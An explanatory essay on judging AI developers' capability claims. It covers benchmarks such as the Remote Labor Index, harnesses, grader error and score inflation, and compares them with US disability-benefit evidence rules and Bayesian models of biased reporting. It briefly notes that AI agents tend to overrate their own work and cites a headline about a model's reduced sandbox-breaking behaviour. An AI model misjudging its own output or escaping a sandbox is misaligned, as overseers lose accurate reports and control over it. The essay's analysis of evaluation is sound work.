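# Weighing AI developers' claims about capability against outside evidence

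## Who reports what an AI system can do, and who has to decide

Before a company hands work to an AI system, or a regulator licenses one, someone has to determine what the system can do. For example, an architecture practice pays freelancers for floor plans, renders and short promotional films, and a developer tells the partners that its newest model can take over much of this work. The partners have no laboratory and a few weeks to decide. If they accept a false claim, their clients get bad drawings, and if they reject a true one, they keep paying for work that a machine would do more cheaply. Licensing bodies and expert panels face the same problem, but their mistakes affect more people.

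The developer in this case is the applicant, the party that asks for a favourable finding about an AI system. The partners are using an evidence scheme, perhaps without knowing it. An evidence scheme is a set of rules for which sources a decision-maker may use, for what, and with how much weight. The partners' scheme may be only a habit of trusting test results over sales calls. A regulator usually has to write its scheme down and defend it.

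### Three kinds of source

Evidence about an AI system comes from its developer, from outside experts and from the people who use it. A self-report is a developer's statement or test result about its system. The term does not cover what a chatbot outputs when asked about its abilities. A designated qualified source is an outside evaluator that a scheme recognises as competent to establish a given kind of fact, much as a court might hear a structural engineer on the strength of a beam but not on a medical question. Lay observation is what users, customers or the public report from experience, without specialist testing. Third-party evidence is any evidence, expert or lay, that the developer did not produce.

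A single product launch can supply evidence from the developer, outside evaluators and users. On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced two versions of one model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is for approved organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) includes a self-reported result from Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, in which Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. Three outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, had tested the model before release. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that, in use, Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities.

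These categories already overlap. Grinstead is a customer, but he is also a specialist with counts from repeated scans, and his team had worked closely with Anthropic all year. Anthropic also passed on an unnamed security firm's finding that every other frontier model the firm tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. That may be good third-party evidence, but it comes in the applicant's words and nobody can ask the firm about it. The outside evaluators become designated qualified sources only when a scheme recognises them, and a developer's invitation to test a model does not count as recognition.

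A developer usually gains by overstating what its model can do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* treated the November scores as good news for a company about to go public, and high scores also help win customers like the architecture practice. A developer can overrate its model in good faith. The incentive can also reverse when capability brings restrictions, as it may when a developer judges its own model against a threshold for help with biological weapons. Anthropic made such a judgment in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

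### How a test produces a score

Most formal evidence of capability is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A simple benchmark could be a hundred mazes, with one point for each maze solved.

The Remote Labor Index is far more elaborate and much closer to what the architects need to know. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they gathered real commissions from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240 of an initial 550 projects. Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median job took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, receives the brief and the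 files. Three trained evaluators then compare its output with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes one project much like the practice's own work. The agent is given a scanned cadastral plan, site photographs and measurements, and has to produce a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, attributed that result to a panel of 40 judges. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

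A held-out benchmark keeps its tasks out of developers' hands so that nobody can tune a model to them. The Remote Labor Index has released ten projects and keeps 230 private. Scale Labs states that only the private ones count towards official scores, but the ten public projects appear to count too, because a published score such as 21.25% is exactly 51 projects out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 produces it. Including them could move a score by about four points at most. Even private tasks pass through a developer's servers when an evaluator tests a model that runs on them, as most leading models do.

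The harness is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that earlier Claude models needed a complicated helper program, with extra tools and map data, to play a Pokémon game, while Fable 5 finished one from screenshots. "The model can play Pokémon" would have been true of both, though the earlier models needed more help from the harness. Since the harness can change the result, Scale Labs lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice on its drug-discovery benchmark, once for each harness.

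Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent in the role of a demanding client, which opened the first agent's files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for revision. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and the evaluators found that this loop improved the results. An evaluator who skipped such steps would have reported a lower score for the same model.

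### From a score to a capability claim

Someone has to supply the argument that connects a score on one test to a claim about what an AI system can do more generally. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, breaks this job into three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Its main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of difficult science questions. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer questions of that sort, but companies have used such scores to support claims about "reasoning" in general, which the test does not establish.

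The guide distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and which a tester can only infer. Arithmetic accuracy is a criterion, and a model that scores well on it can reasonably serve as a calculator. The same score is weak evidence of intelligence, which is a construct. An applicant who moves from a claim about a criterion to a claim about a construct should give the decision-maker more evidence, even if every number in the application is correct.

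Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses mazes to distinguish a test score from a capability. Solving 80% of a set of mazes is probably better than solving 50%, but the score tells us little about the system unless we know how hard the mazes were. A statement of capability would be something like the largest maze the system can reliably solve, and it should stay the same when the mix of easy and hard mazes changes. This matters to Burden because people evaluate systems to predict how they will perform after deployment.

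On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic gives the model a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. If all 240 projects count, the model's work was at least as good as a paid professional's on 99 of them. The score is far higher than the 2.5% of a year earlier, and it is more directly relevant to the practice's decision than any exam score could be.

It still does not mean that the model can do two-fifths of freelance work, let alone two-fifths of this practice's. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the makers left out physical labour, jobs whose results take months to judge, and anything that requires direct contact with a client, which takes up much of an architect's time. The average also mixes trades in which models do well with trades in which they do badly. The partners cannot reduce their risk by handing over only the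 short jobs, because the Center for AI Safety found that, for the models it tested up to Fable 5, success did not fall as the human working time rose.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got a less flattering result when it tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although the two models in the title lead Epoch AI's own index of general capability. The two results do not conflict, because the tasks and the standard were both different. The practice should find out which set of tasks is more like its own work.

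### Four questions about any score

Many scores are neither "self-reported" nor "third-party", so that distinction is not enough to decide which scores to discount. For any score, a decision-maker should ask who wrote the test, who ran and graded it, who chose the settings and who published the result.

Sometimes a developer writes a test, runs it on its own models and reports the results, as Anthropic did with CVE Rediscovery. At the other extreme, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's own evaluations of public models. Other cases are mixed. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page takes its results from the leaderboards of the benchmark's two makers, so a buyer who found the same score in all three places would have only one measurement.

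The choice of settings is the easiest to overlook. Fable 5's safeguards blocked some requests, and outside testers had to decide how to handle them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that they could count a refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded that substitution on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Both choices are defensible, but they measure different things, and the benchmark's name does not show which one the tester made.

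Outsiders wrote the Remote Labor Index, and Anthropic announced the 41.3% score, but it is less clear who ran and graded the test. Anthropic's product page does not name the grader and refers readers to the model's system card, a long technical report, for methods. The grader was probably Scale Labs, which does the manual grading for the index and accepts requests to evaluate models. Anthropic's figures for three other models, 21.3%, 20.8% and 17.9%, are the rounded scores from Scale Labs' leaderboard of 22 October. Anthropic also marks one benchmark in its table, a robotics simulation, as run internally, but not the Remote Labor Index. That an outsider graded the test is an inference, however, and a buyer with money at stake should not have to make it.

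Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. On newer models it passed far too much work: 17.9% of projects for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where humans passed 6.25%, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, where humans passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The bathroom project shows how such errors arise. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model supposedly behind it was crude. Only a grader who opened the 3D file would notice. If software had graded Fable 5.2, the practice would have to interpret the 41.3% figure very differently.

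The settings are also only partly public. Anthropic labels the run "high effort", which refers to how much computation the model may spend on a task, and notes that this was not the model's highest setting. The product page gives no spending limit per project. The Center for AI Safety had allowed $50 for earlier models, and $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. Without knowing the limit and the harness for the new run, outsiders can't work out how much of the rise from 17.9% to 41.3% came from the model and how much, if any, came from a more generous test. The partners can ask Scale Labs about this, and about how the model did on the architecture projects alone.

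## How disability-benefit law ranks the same three kinds of source

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people too ill or injured to work. Unlike the architecture partners, who can keep their evidence scheme in their heads, the agency has had to publish its scheme, defend it in court and rewrite it. Its officials hear from the claimant, who gains from a favourable decision, from clinicians, and from relatives, neighbours and employers who have watched the claimant cope. These sources resemble a developer, outside evaluators and users closely enough to make the agency's experience worth studying.

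An adult counts as disabled if a "medically determinable" impairment prevents substantial paid work and is likely to last at least a year or to cause death. The threshold for substantial work is $1,690 a month in earnings, or $2,830 for blind claimants, according to slides the agency presented at the National Academies workshop *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026). Officials first ask whether the claimant already earns that much. They then ask whether the claimant has a severe impairment, whether it matches or equals an entry on a published list of very serious conditions, and, if not, whether the claimant could still do their old job or adjust to another.

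Congress left disability out of the original Social Security Act of 1935, partly because lawmakers feared they could not define it tightly enough to keep a benefit programme under control. When Congress added disability benefits in the 1950s, it required medical proof to address that fear. Bloch (2007), in *Medical Proof, Social Policy, and Social Security's Medically Centered Definition of Disability*, argues that this requirement exists mainly to contain the programme, and that the Social Security Administration may be giving medical expertise a larger part in deciding who gets benefits than Congress intended. A strict requirement for proof can therefore reflect lawmakers' worries about cost as much as their views about which witnesses are reliable.

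### Establishing that an impairment exists

The Social Security Administration's *Establishing that you have a medically determinable impairment(s)* (2017) requires a claimant to have objective medical evidence from an "acceptable medical source". This evidence consists of signs, laboratory findings or both. A sign is an abnormality, such as reduced movement in a joint, that a clinician can observe apart from what the claimant reports. Laboratory findings include X-rays and the results of psychological tests.

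The claimant's account of symptoms cannot establish an impairment, and neither can a diagnosis or a medical opinion, even from an acceptable source. The agency thus restricts both who supplies the evidence and what kind of evidence it is. At this stage, even an eminent surgeon's letter about a patient's bad back cannot establish an impairment without the findings behind it.

This is hardest on people whose conditions produce little objective evidence. When the Social Security Administration revised its evidence rules, some commenters objected that claimants with migraine or mental illness would find it "extremely difficult" to qualify. The agency replied in *Revisions to Rules Regarding the Evaluation of Medical Evidence* (2017) that this was already its policy, and that a clinician's observations of abnormal mood, memory or behaviour count as signs. Counting these observations helps someone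 with depression more than someone with migraine, who may look well at the appointment.

If the file lacks adequate findings, the agency can send the claimant for a consultative examination. When officials need that examination to establish an impairment, the Social Security Administration (2024) requires an acceptable medical source to examine the claimant in person.

Acceptable medical sources are the law's version of designated qualified sources, and most are designated only for a narrow scope. The Social Security Administration's *Categories of Evidence* lists optometrists only for visual disorders and the measurement of vision, and podiatrists only for the foot, or for the foot and ankle if their state licence extends that far. A school psychologist can establish an intellectual or learning disability but not, for example, schizophrenia. The agency accepted that audiologists can establish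 some balance disorders, but only within their licensed scope, because problems with the muscles, heart or eyes can also affect balance.

Professions compete to get onto the list. In 2017 the agency added audiologists, physician assistants and advanced practice nurses, and refused clinical social workers, physical therapists and chiropractors. It required licensing to be rigorous and similar from state to state, and found that titles, required hours of experience and scope of practice varied too much in the professions it refused. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Revisions to Rules* (2016), NOSSCR, a bar association for lawyers who represent claimants, had argued for including social workers. It cited an estimate that they make up 60% of mental health professionals, compared with 10% for psychiatrists, and pointed out that a social worker often knows the most about the claimant's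 mental condition.

Both arguments have merit. A licence is evidence that a person can apply a technique properly, while months of weekly sessions are evidence that the person knows the claimant. The agency's preference for the licence is reasonable for establishing that an impairment exists, but it disadvantages people who can afford to see a social worker and not a psychiatrist.

### Measuring how severe it is

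Once an acceptable source has established an impairment, officials consider evidence from everyone. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 16-3p* (2016), a ruling on how to evaluate symptoms, illustrates this with a claimant whose knee X-ray shows mild degeneration but who reports extreme pain on standing and walking. The X-ray establishes an impairment that could reasonably be expected to cause pain, and officials do not ask at that point whether it could cause so much pain. They then use the whole record to judge how intense the pain is and how much it limits the claimant.

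Officials consider the claimant's own account but compare it with the rest of the evidence. In another of the ruling's examples, a claimant with weak results on a strength test reports that for a year pain has kept him or her from standing or walking for more than a few minutes a day. Someone that inactive should show some muscle wasting, so its absence may count against the claim. Officials also check whether the claimant has given the same account at other times and to other agencies. Repeated attempts to get relief, such as trying new drugs or seeing new specialists, tend to support a report of severe pain.

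Under the Social Security Administration's *How we evaluate symptoms, including pain*, officials may not reject a claimant's statements about severity solely because the objective evidence fails to substantiate them. People with the same X-ray findings can have very different symptoms. In a 2016 ruling, the agency dropped the word "credibility" because officials were supposed to assess symptoms, not the claimant's character.

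Family, friends, employers, teachers and clergy can also give evidence at this stage. They see the claimant on ordinary days, which a doctor rarely does. The table shows what each kind of evidence can be used for.

| Evidence | Can it establish an impairment? | Can it help to show severity? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs or laboratory findings from an acceptable medical source | Yes, within the source's scope | Yes |
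| Findings from another clinician, such as a physical therapist | No | Yes |
| A medical opinion about what the claimant can still do | No | Yes |
| The claimant's own statements | No | Yes |
| Statements from family, employers and other lay people | No | Yes |
| Another agency's decision that the claimant is disabled | No | No, though the evidence behind it can |

The last row caused a dispute. The Department of Veterans Affairs rates veterans' disabilities, and the Social Security Administration regards those ratings as "inherently neither valuable nor persuasive", because the two programmes ask different questions. NOSSCR pointed to the Social Security Administration's own research, in which veterans with a 100% rating were substantially more likely than other applicants to qualify. The agency described their success rate as only "slightly higher", and noted that it still turned down nearly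 a third of them on medical or vocational grounds. But a rating is informative if people who have it succeed more often than people who do not, even if many of them are turned down. The agency's better argument is that its officials can obtain the veterans' medical records and judge those directly.

### From the treating doctor to the quality of the opinion

The Social Security Administration's *Evaluating opinion evidence for claims filed before March 27, 2017* defines a "treating source" as an acceptable medical source with an ongoing relationship with the patient. Under the rules for those claims, officials had to give a treating source's opinion controlling weight if accepted clinical techniques supported it well and it was not inconsistent with other substantial evidence. When an opinion did not meet that test, officials still generally preferred doctors who had treated the claimant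 to those who had only examined the claimant, and doctors who had examined the claimant to those who had only reviewed the records. The reasoning was that a doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things about the patient's condition that a single examination cannot show.

This rule had sensible limits. If a patient complained of neck pain during eye examinations, officials gave the ophthalmologist's opinion on that pain less weight than the opinion of a doctor who had treated it. A doctor did not count as a treating source if the claimant had seen them only to get a report for the claim.

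For claims filed on or after 27 March 2017, officials no longer defer to any medical opinion or give it a fixed weight. Under the Social Security Administration's *How we consider and articulate medical opinions and prior administrative medical findings* (2022), they judge how persuasive each opinion is, mainly by its supportability and consistency. Supportability is how well the source backs the opinion with relevant objective evidence and explanation. Consistency is how well the opinion agrees with evidence from other medical and nonmedical sources. Officials must explain in writing how they applied both factors. They may also discuss other factors, such as the length of the treatment relationship and the source's specialty, and must do so when two differing opinions are equally well supported and equally consistent with the record.

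The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rule already denied controlling weight to opinions that were badly supported or conflicted with the record. It matters most when a treating doctor and a rival expert both make a decent case. Officials used to prefer the treating doctor's opinion, but now they have no instruction to prefer either. The Social Security Administration's current instructions to staff, *Evaluating Medical Opinions and Prior Administrative Medical Findings* (2026), still bar officials from using opinions to meet the entry requirement of establishing an impairment.

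The agency gave several reasons. Patients increasingly see several clinicians in managed care, so fewer have one doctor who knows them well. Federal courts had been asking whether officials gave treating doctors enough weight, when the courts' job was to ask whether substantial evidence supported the decision. And in the agency's experience since 1991, supportability and consistency had been the most important factors and the more objective ones.

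It also cited a remark by the US Supreme Court in a 2003 case about private disability plans, *Black & Decker Disability Plan v. Nord*. The court observed that if a consultant hired by a plan may have an incentive to find a claimant "not disabled", a treating doctor may favour "disabled" in a close case. NOSSCR replied that the court was drawing a comparison and had not found that treating doctors are biased. NOSSCR is right, and the remark doesn't measure how often either kind of doctor slants an opinion. But any scheme for weighing evidence faces the problem the court described, since the doctor may want to help a patient and the consultant may want more work from whoever is paying.

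The agency received 383 comments, many of them hostile. NOSSCR argued that the new rule gave officials too much discretion and too little direction, and that decisions would become harder to follow and to challenge. It also complained that, as far as it knew, the agency had never decided a sample of claims under both sets of rules and compared the results. The agency's reply to its critics describes no such trial. The agency cited an accuracy rate of nearly 98% for initial decisions in 2015, but officials had made those decisions under the old rules, so the figure cannot show that the new ones are better. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body whose advice the agency largely followed, described expected gains in accuracy and consistency in a press release, ACUS (2017), but nobody in this argument had measured them.

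Some objections changed the final rule. The agency had planned to let officials skip explaining how they weighed opinions from clinicians who are not acceptable medical sources, unless they found those opinions the most persuasive. After the comments, it required an explanation for every medical source. It also demoted two proposed factors, familiarity with the file and understanding of the agency's policies, because critics pointed out that they would favour the agency's own consultants. Officials must also consider what lay people such as a claimant's sister or employer report, but this rule does not require them to explain how they weighed it. Without that requirement, an official may well ignore such a witness, and the claimant will have trouble proving it.

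### The rule in court

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, upheld the new rules in *Cross v. O'Malley* (2024). A decision from Utah shows more clearly how they work.

Tyler N., a veteran, had post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety and a damaged spine. Nobody disputed that he had these impairments, but there was disagreement about how much they limited him, especially his memory. His therapist, a clinical social worker, wrote that he had "extreme difficulty" remembering appointments and daily tasks. The administrative law judge, the agency official who hears appeals, found this unpersuasive because the therapist had cited no medical records and other clinicians had repeatedly examined him and found his memory intact.

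Magistrate Judge Daphne Oberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah let that decision stand in *Tyler N. v. Leland Dudek* (2025). She agreed that it would have been wrong to dismiss the therapist's opinion merely because social workers are not acceptable medical sources. She also found that the official was partly mistaken in writing that the therapist gave no basis for her opinion, since she had explained that Tyler N. often forgot appointments and needed a fixed day and time. But the lack of supporting records was a valid reason to give the opinion little weight, and the other examinations were substantial evidence. The official could also give little weight to Tyler N.'s 100% disability rating from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

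The case shows both the appeal of the newer rule and its weakness. The official had to give reasons that a court could check, and the court caught an error. But a federal court does not reweigh the evidence, so one sound reason on each factor was enough. The court did not have to decide whether brief checks in a consulting room are a better guide to a man's memory than his repeatedly missing appointments.

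### What an untrained witness can establish

Veterans' law has a different test for lay evidence. Under the Department of Veterans Affairs' regulation, 38 CFR 3.159, lay evidence is competent if the witness knows the facts and describes things that a lay person can observe. Diagnoses and medical opinions must come from people with suitable education, training or experience. Competence therefore depends much more on whether the particular statement requires expertise than on the witness's general status.

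In *Jandreau v. Nicholson* (2007), a veteran said that he had dislocated his shoulder in training, but his service records had burned in a fire. A federal appeals court held that lay evidence can sometimes establish even a diagnosis. It suggested that a lay person may be able to identify a simple condition such as a broken leg, but not a form of cancer. If a witness is competent to identify a condition, officials must consider the testimony, but they may still decide that the witness is mistaken or lying.

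The veterans' rule is more generous than the Social Security rule, under which no lay statement can establish an impairment, however obvious the condition. It is also harder to administer, because someone must decide in each case what an untrained person could have seen. The veterans' approach is attractive for AI because untrained people can see some failures for themselves. An architect's client can report that an AI-generated floor plan has no door to the bathroom, and no laboratory needs to confirm it. But the client can't tell from one bad plan how often the system makes such mistakes.

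### Medicine's own rankings

Doctors have had a similar argument about research. From the 1990s, advocates of evidence-based medicine ranked studies by design. They usually put systematic reviews and randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, at the top. They put studies that only observe patients lower, and expert opinion at or near the bottom.

GRADE, which an international group of researchers began developing in 2000, made the ranking more flexible. In its standard form, a body of evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and one from observational studies starts at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, evidence that only indirectly addresses the question, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can also raise it, most often for observational studies, for example when the effect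 is very large. Badly run trials can therefore be rated below good observational studies.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga, in *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), argued that medicine should give up such rankings, even the sophisticated ones, because the quality of evidence depends on many features of a study and a ranking based mainly on design ignores most of them. Jeremy Howick, in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), defended a more modest position. He argued that randomised trials deserve their place because they generally rule out more rival explanations, but that an observational study is good enough when the effect it finds is too large for any plausible bias to explain.

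Howick's position seems the better guide because it keeps the reason for the ranking in view. Fixed rules also have a practical justification that has little to do with the theory of evidence. They limit what an interested party can achieve by clever argument and what a careless or biased official can do unobserved. NOSSCR's complaint about discretion was essentially about this. Social Security law now combines a firm rule for establishing an impairment with a flexible one for measuring it.

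### How far the comparison with AI holds

If a regulator applied the two-stage rule to AI, a designated qualified source would first have to produce test results to establish a capability, and the developer's announcement would not be enough. An evaluator qualified to test for software vulnerabilities would not automatically be qualified to judge floor plans. After that, the developer's account and users' experience would help show how far the capability extends. This is an analogy, not a legal doctrine, and some parts of it fit better than others.

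A disability claimant gains by seeming less able than they are, whereas an AI developer usually gains by making its model seem more able. A doctor who tests a claimant's grip therefore has to consider whether the claimant is really trying. Muscle wasting is valuable evidence because a claimant can't produce it by holding back during an examination. When a developer wants a high score, the evaluator has to consider other problems, such as whether the model has seen the tasks before. The AI counterpart of muscle wasting is a result that is hard to inflate, such as a score on a held-out benchmark. A developer has the same incentive as the claimant only if it would gain from a finding of low capability.

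A developer may choose the benchmark, the harness and the computing budget, and then decide which results to publish, whereas a patient does not choose the X-ray machine or its settings. Claimants do have some choice of doctor, and the older rule accounted for this by not counting a doctor seen only for a report as a treating doctor. An evaluator whom a developer brings in just before a launch seems more like that doctor than like a family physician. This comparison does not settle what would make such an evaluator independent, and AI has no ready equivalent of the state medical licence on which the agency relies.

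Medical findings are also more firmly connected to what they measure. An X-ray can show that a joint is worn, though not how much it hurts. A benchmark score can be just as exact without making clear which capability it reflects, as in Stanford HAI's example of science questions and "reasoning". An AI scheme that accepted any score from a qualified evaluator would copy the form of the medical rule but omit its main safeguard.

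Supportability is easy to apply to AI developers' claims. When Anthropic passed on an unnamed security firm's praise for Mythos 5.2, it gave readers a conclusion with no supporting records, and the official in Utah faulted the therapist's letter for the same reason. Consistency needs more care. The Social Security Administration acknowledges that the history in a doctor's notes very often comes from the patient, so a claimant's story may agree with the medical record because the claimant supplied both, just as several websites may repeat one benchmark score. Before counting agreement in a claim's favour, a decision-maker should find out whether the sources made separate observations.

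Evidence about an AI goes out of date faster than evidence about a disability usually does. The agency looks for impairments that last at least a year, and a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient is useful because the patient remains the same person. By contrast, Fable's score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled from one version to the next, and a user with a year's experience of "Claude" has mostly been observing models that the company has since replaced.

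Some of the law's leniency has no place in an AI scheme. The agency must make every reasonable effort to collect records from a claimant's own clinicians, and it can arrange an examination when those records are not enough. It does this for people who are often ill and poor and may have no lawyer. A developer has its own laboratory and records, and usually a good deal of money. If its evidence is insufficient, the decision-maker can ask for more and refuse the application until the developer provides it.

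## How much a report is worth when the reporter gains from it

A developer's own test result can be useful evidence even though the developer gains from reporting it. Its value depends on how much more likely the developer would be to report that result if its claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, expresses this comparison as a number.

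### A reported pass

Suppose the architecture partners want to know whether a model can draw floor plans to their standard. Before they see any results, they put the probability at 0.3. Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The partners' odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, writes the rule in a form equivalent to this:

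odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If capable models pass a floor-plan test 90% of the time, incapable models pass it 10% of the time, and the developer always reports what happened, a reported pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. This raises the partners' odds to about 3.9, a probability of 0.79.

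Now suppose the developer turns half of its failures into reported passes. A capable model fails 10% of the time, so its rate of reported passes rises from 90% to 95%. An incapable model fails 90% of the time, so its rate rises from 10% to 55%. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.95/0.55, about 1.7, and a reported pass now raises the partners' probability that the model is capable only from 0.3 to 0.43. If they took the report at face value, they would still put that probability at 0.79.

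| Share of failures reported as passes | Likelihood ratio of a reported pass | Belief after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Even a little dishonesty makes a developer's report much weaker evidence of capability. Incapable models fail so often that counting just a tenth of their failures as passes nearly doubles their reported passes and cuts the likelihood ratio by almost half.

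The partners will seldom know the share for a particular developer. If half of all developers convert every failure, the other half convert none, and the partners cannot tell them apart, the ratio is again 0.95/0.55. An honest developer's pass then counts for no more than a dishonest one's, which gives the honest developer a good reason to pay for outside checks. A buyer who could confirm its honesty would give its pass the full ratio of 9.

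### Admissions that cost the developer something

The developer in this example still admits half of its failures. The partners see an admitted failure 5% of the time if the model is capable and 45% of the time if it is not, which gives a ratio of 1/9. A failure reported by an honest developer would give the same ratio, because hiding half the failures halves both percentages. After seeing an admitted failure, the partners lower their probability that the model is capable from 0.3 to about 0.05.

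This arithmetic supports giving weight to statements against interest, which are reports that harm the party making them. A developer's wish for sales could lead it to report a pass whether or not its model is any good, but can't explain why it would report a failure. The partners can therefore discount the developer's good news heavily and accept its bad news almost fully without being inconsistent.

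The ratio stays at 1/9 only if the developer hides failures at the same rate whether or not the model is capable. If the developer knows when its model is incapable, and hides 80% of failures then but only 20% when the model is capable, an admitted failure has a ratio of 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, and belief falls only to 0.16. A developer that believes in its model may instead dismiss most failures as flukes, which makes the few it admits stronger evidence against capability than a ratio of 1/9 implies.

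The admission also has to go against the company's interest. A company may confess to a small weakness to make a large claim sound more candid, and a company that would gain from a finding of low capability loses nothing by reporting a failure. Finally, the test has to be sound. If poor elicitation made capable models fail half the time, even a failure reported by an honest developer would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.5/0.9, and the partners should hardly change their minds.

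### Inflated scores without a false number

In the example, a reported pass lost its value because the developer turned failures into passes. If the developer had left those failures unreported, a reported pass would still have a ratio of 9. So the partners should worry most about ways of turning a failure into a pass. One of the easiest is to run the test again, which the developer can do without lying.

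A developer that publishes its best run reports a score that its model really achieved, but that score tends to exceed the model's average. Suppose a model's benchmark score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. This is plausible, since a model with an independent one-in-five chance on each of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, although a model that always succeeded on the same projects would not vary at all. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the runs are independent, the best of two runs will exceed the true mean by 1.4 points on average, the best of ten by about 3.8, and the best of a hundred by 6.3. The first few extra runs therefore bring most of the gain.

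The effect is larger when the test is scored pass or fail. With a 5% false-positive rate, an incapable model that takes the test ten times has a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). On the partners' test, with its 10% rate, the chance is 65%. A capable model is almost certain to pass at least once in ten tries, so a report that the model passed has a ratio of about 1.5 and raises the partners' belief to 0.40. That is slightly lower than their belief should be after a report from the developer that falsified half its failures.

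A developer can search over prompts, harnesses or benchmarks in the same way. The partners can correct for this by finding out how many runs there were. If they know a score is the best of ten, they can subtract 3.8 points. If they have all ten scores, they can take the average, which has a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

### Claims that nobody can check

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what an interested party's message can convey when both sides understand the incentives. A later paper, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts most of this work by whether the sender can lie.

 

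In the first family of models, called cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender in such a case will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a developer reports a model's score to its partners, and the true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The partners want to rely on the model exactly as much as its score warrants, but the developer wants them to rely on it as if the score were 10 points higher. If the partners believed exact scores, the developer would add 10 points. The partners would learn to subtract 10, the developer would add more, and soon the partners could learn nothing from an exact score.

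A vaguer claim can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether the score is above or below 30. The partners treat "below" as 15 and "above" as 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose true score is 30 would like them to act on 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so either message suits it equally well. With a lower score it prefers to say "below", and with a higher score "above", so it has no reason to lie.

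A message can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. In this example, once the developer wants 25 extra points or more, even the two-way report is no longer informative. A developer that wants the sale whatever its model can do is a more extreme case, because it will send whichever message produces a sale. A general claim about "reasoning" on a product page is close to this extreme, but a score on a public benchmark is not, since outsiders can rerun the test and a false number could embarrass the company.

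### What silence reveals

In the second family of models, the sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. Milgrom (1981) and Grossman (1981) began this line of work, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Milgrom's example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very bad, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

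In a simple example, four developers have scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a buyer knows that all four ran the test. If none of them published, the buyer would assume each had the average score, 50, so the developers with 60 and 80 do better by publishing. The buyer would then assume an average of 30 for the two that stayed silent, so the developer with 40 publishes too. That leaves only the developer with 20, and the buyer can work out its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

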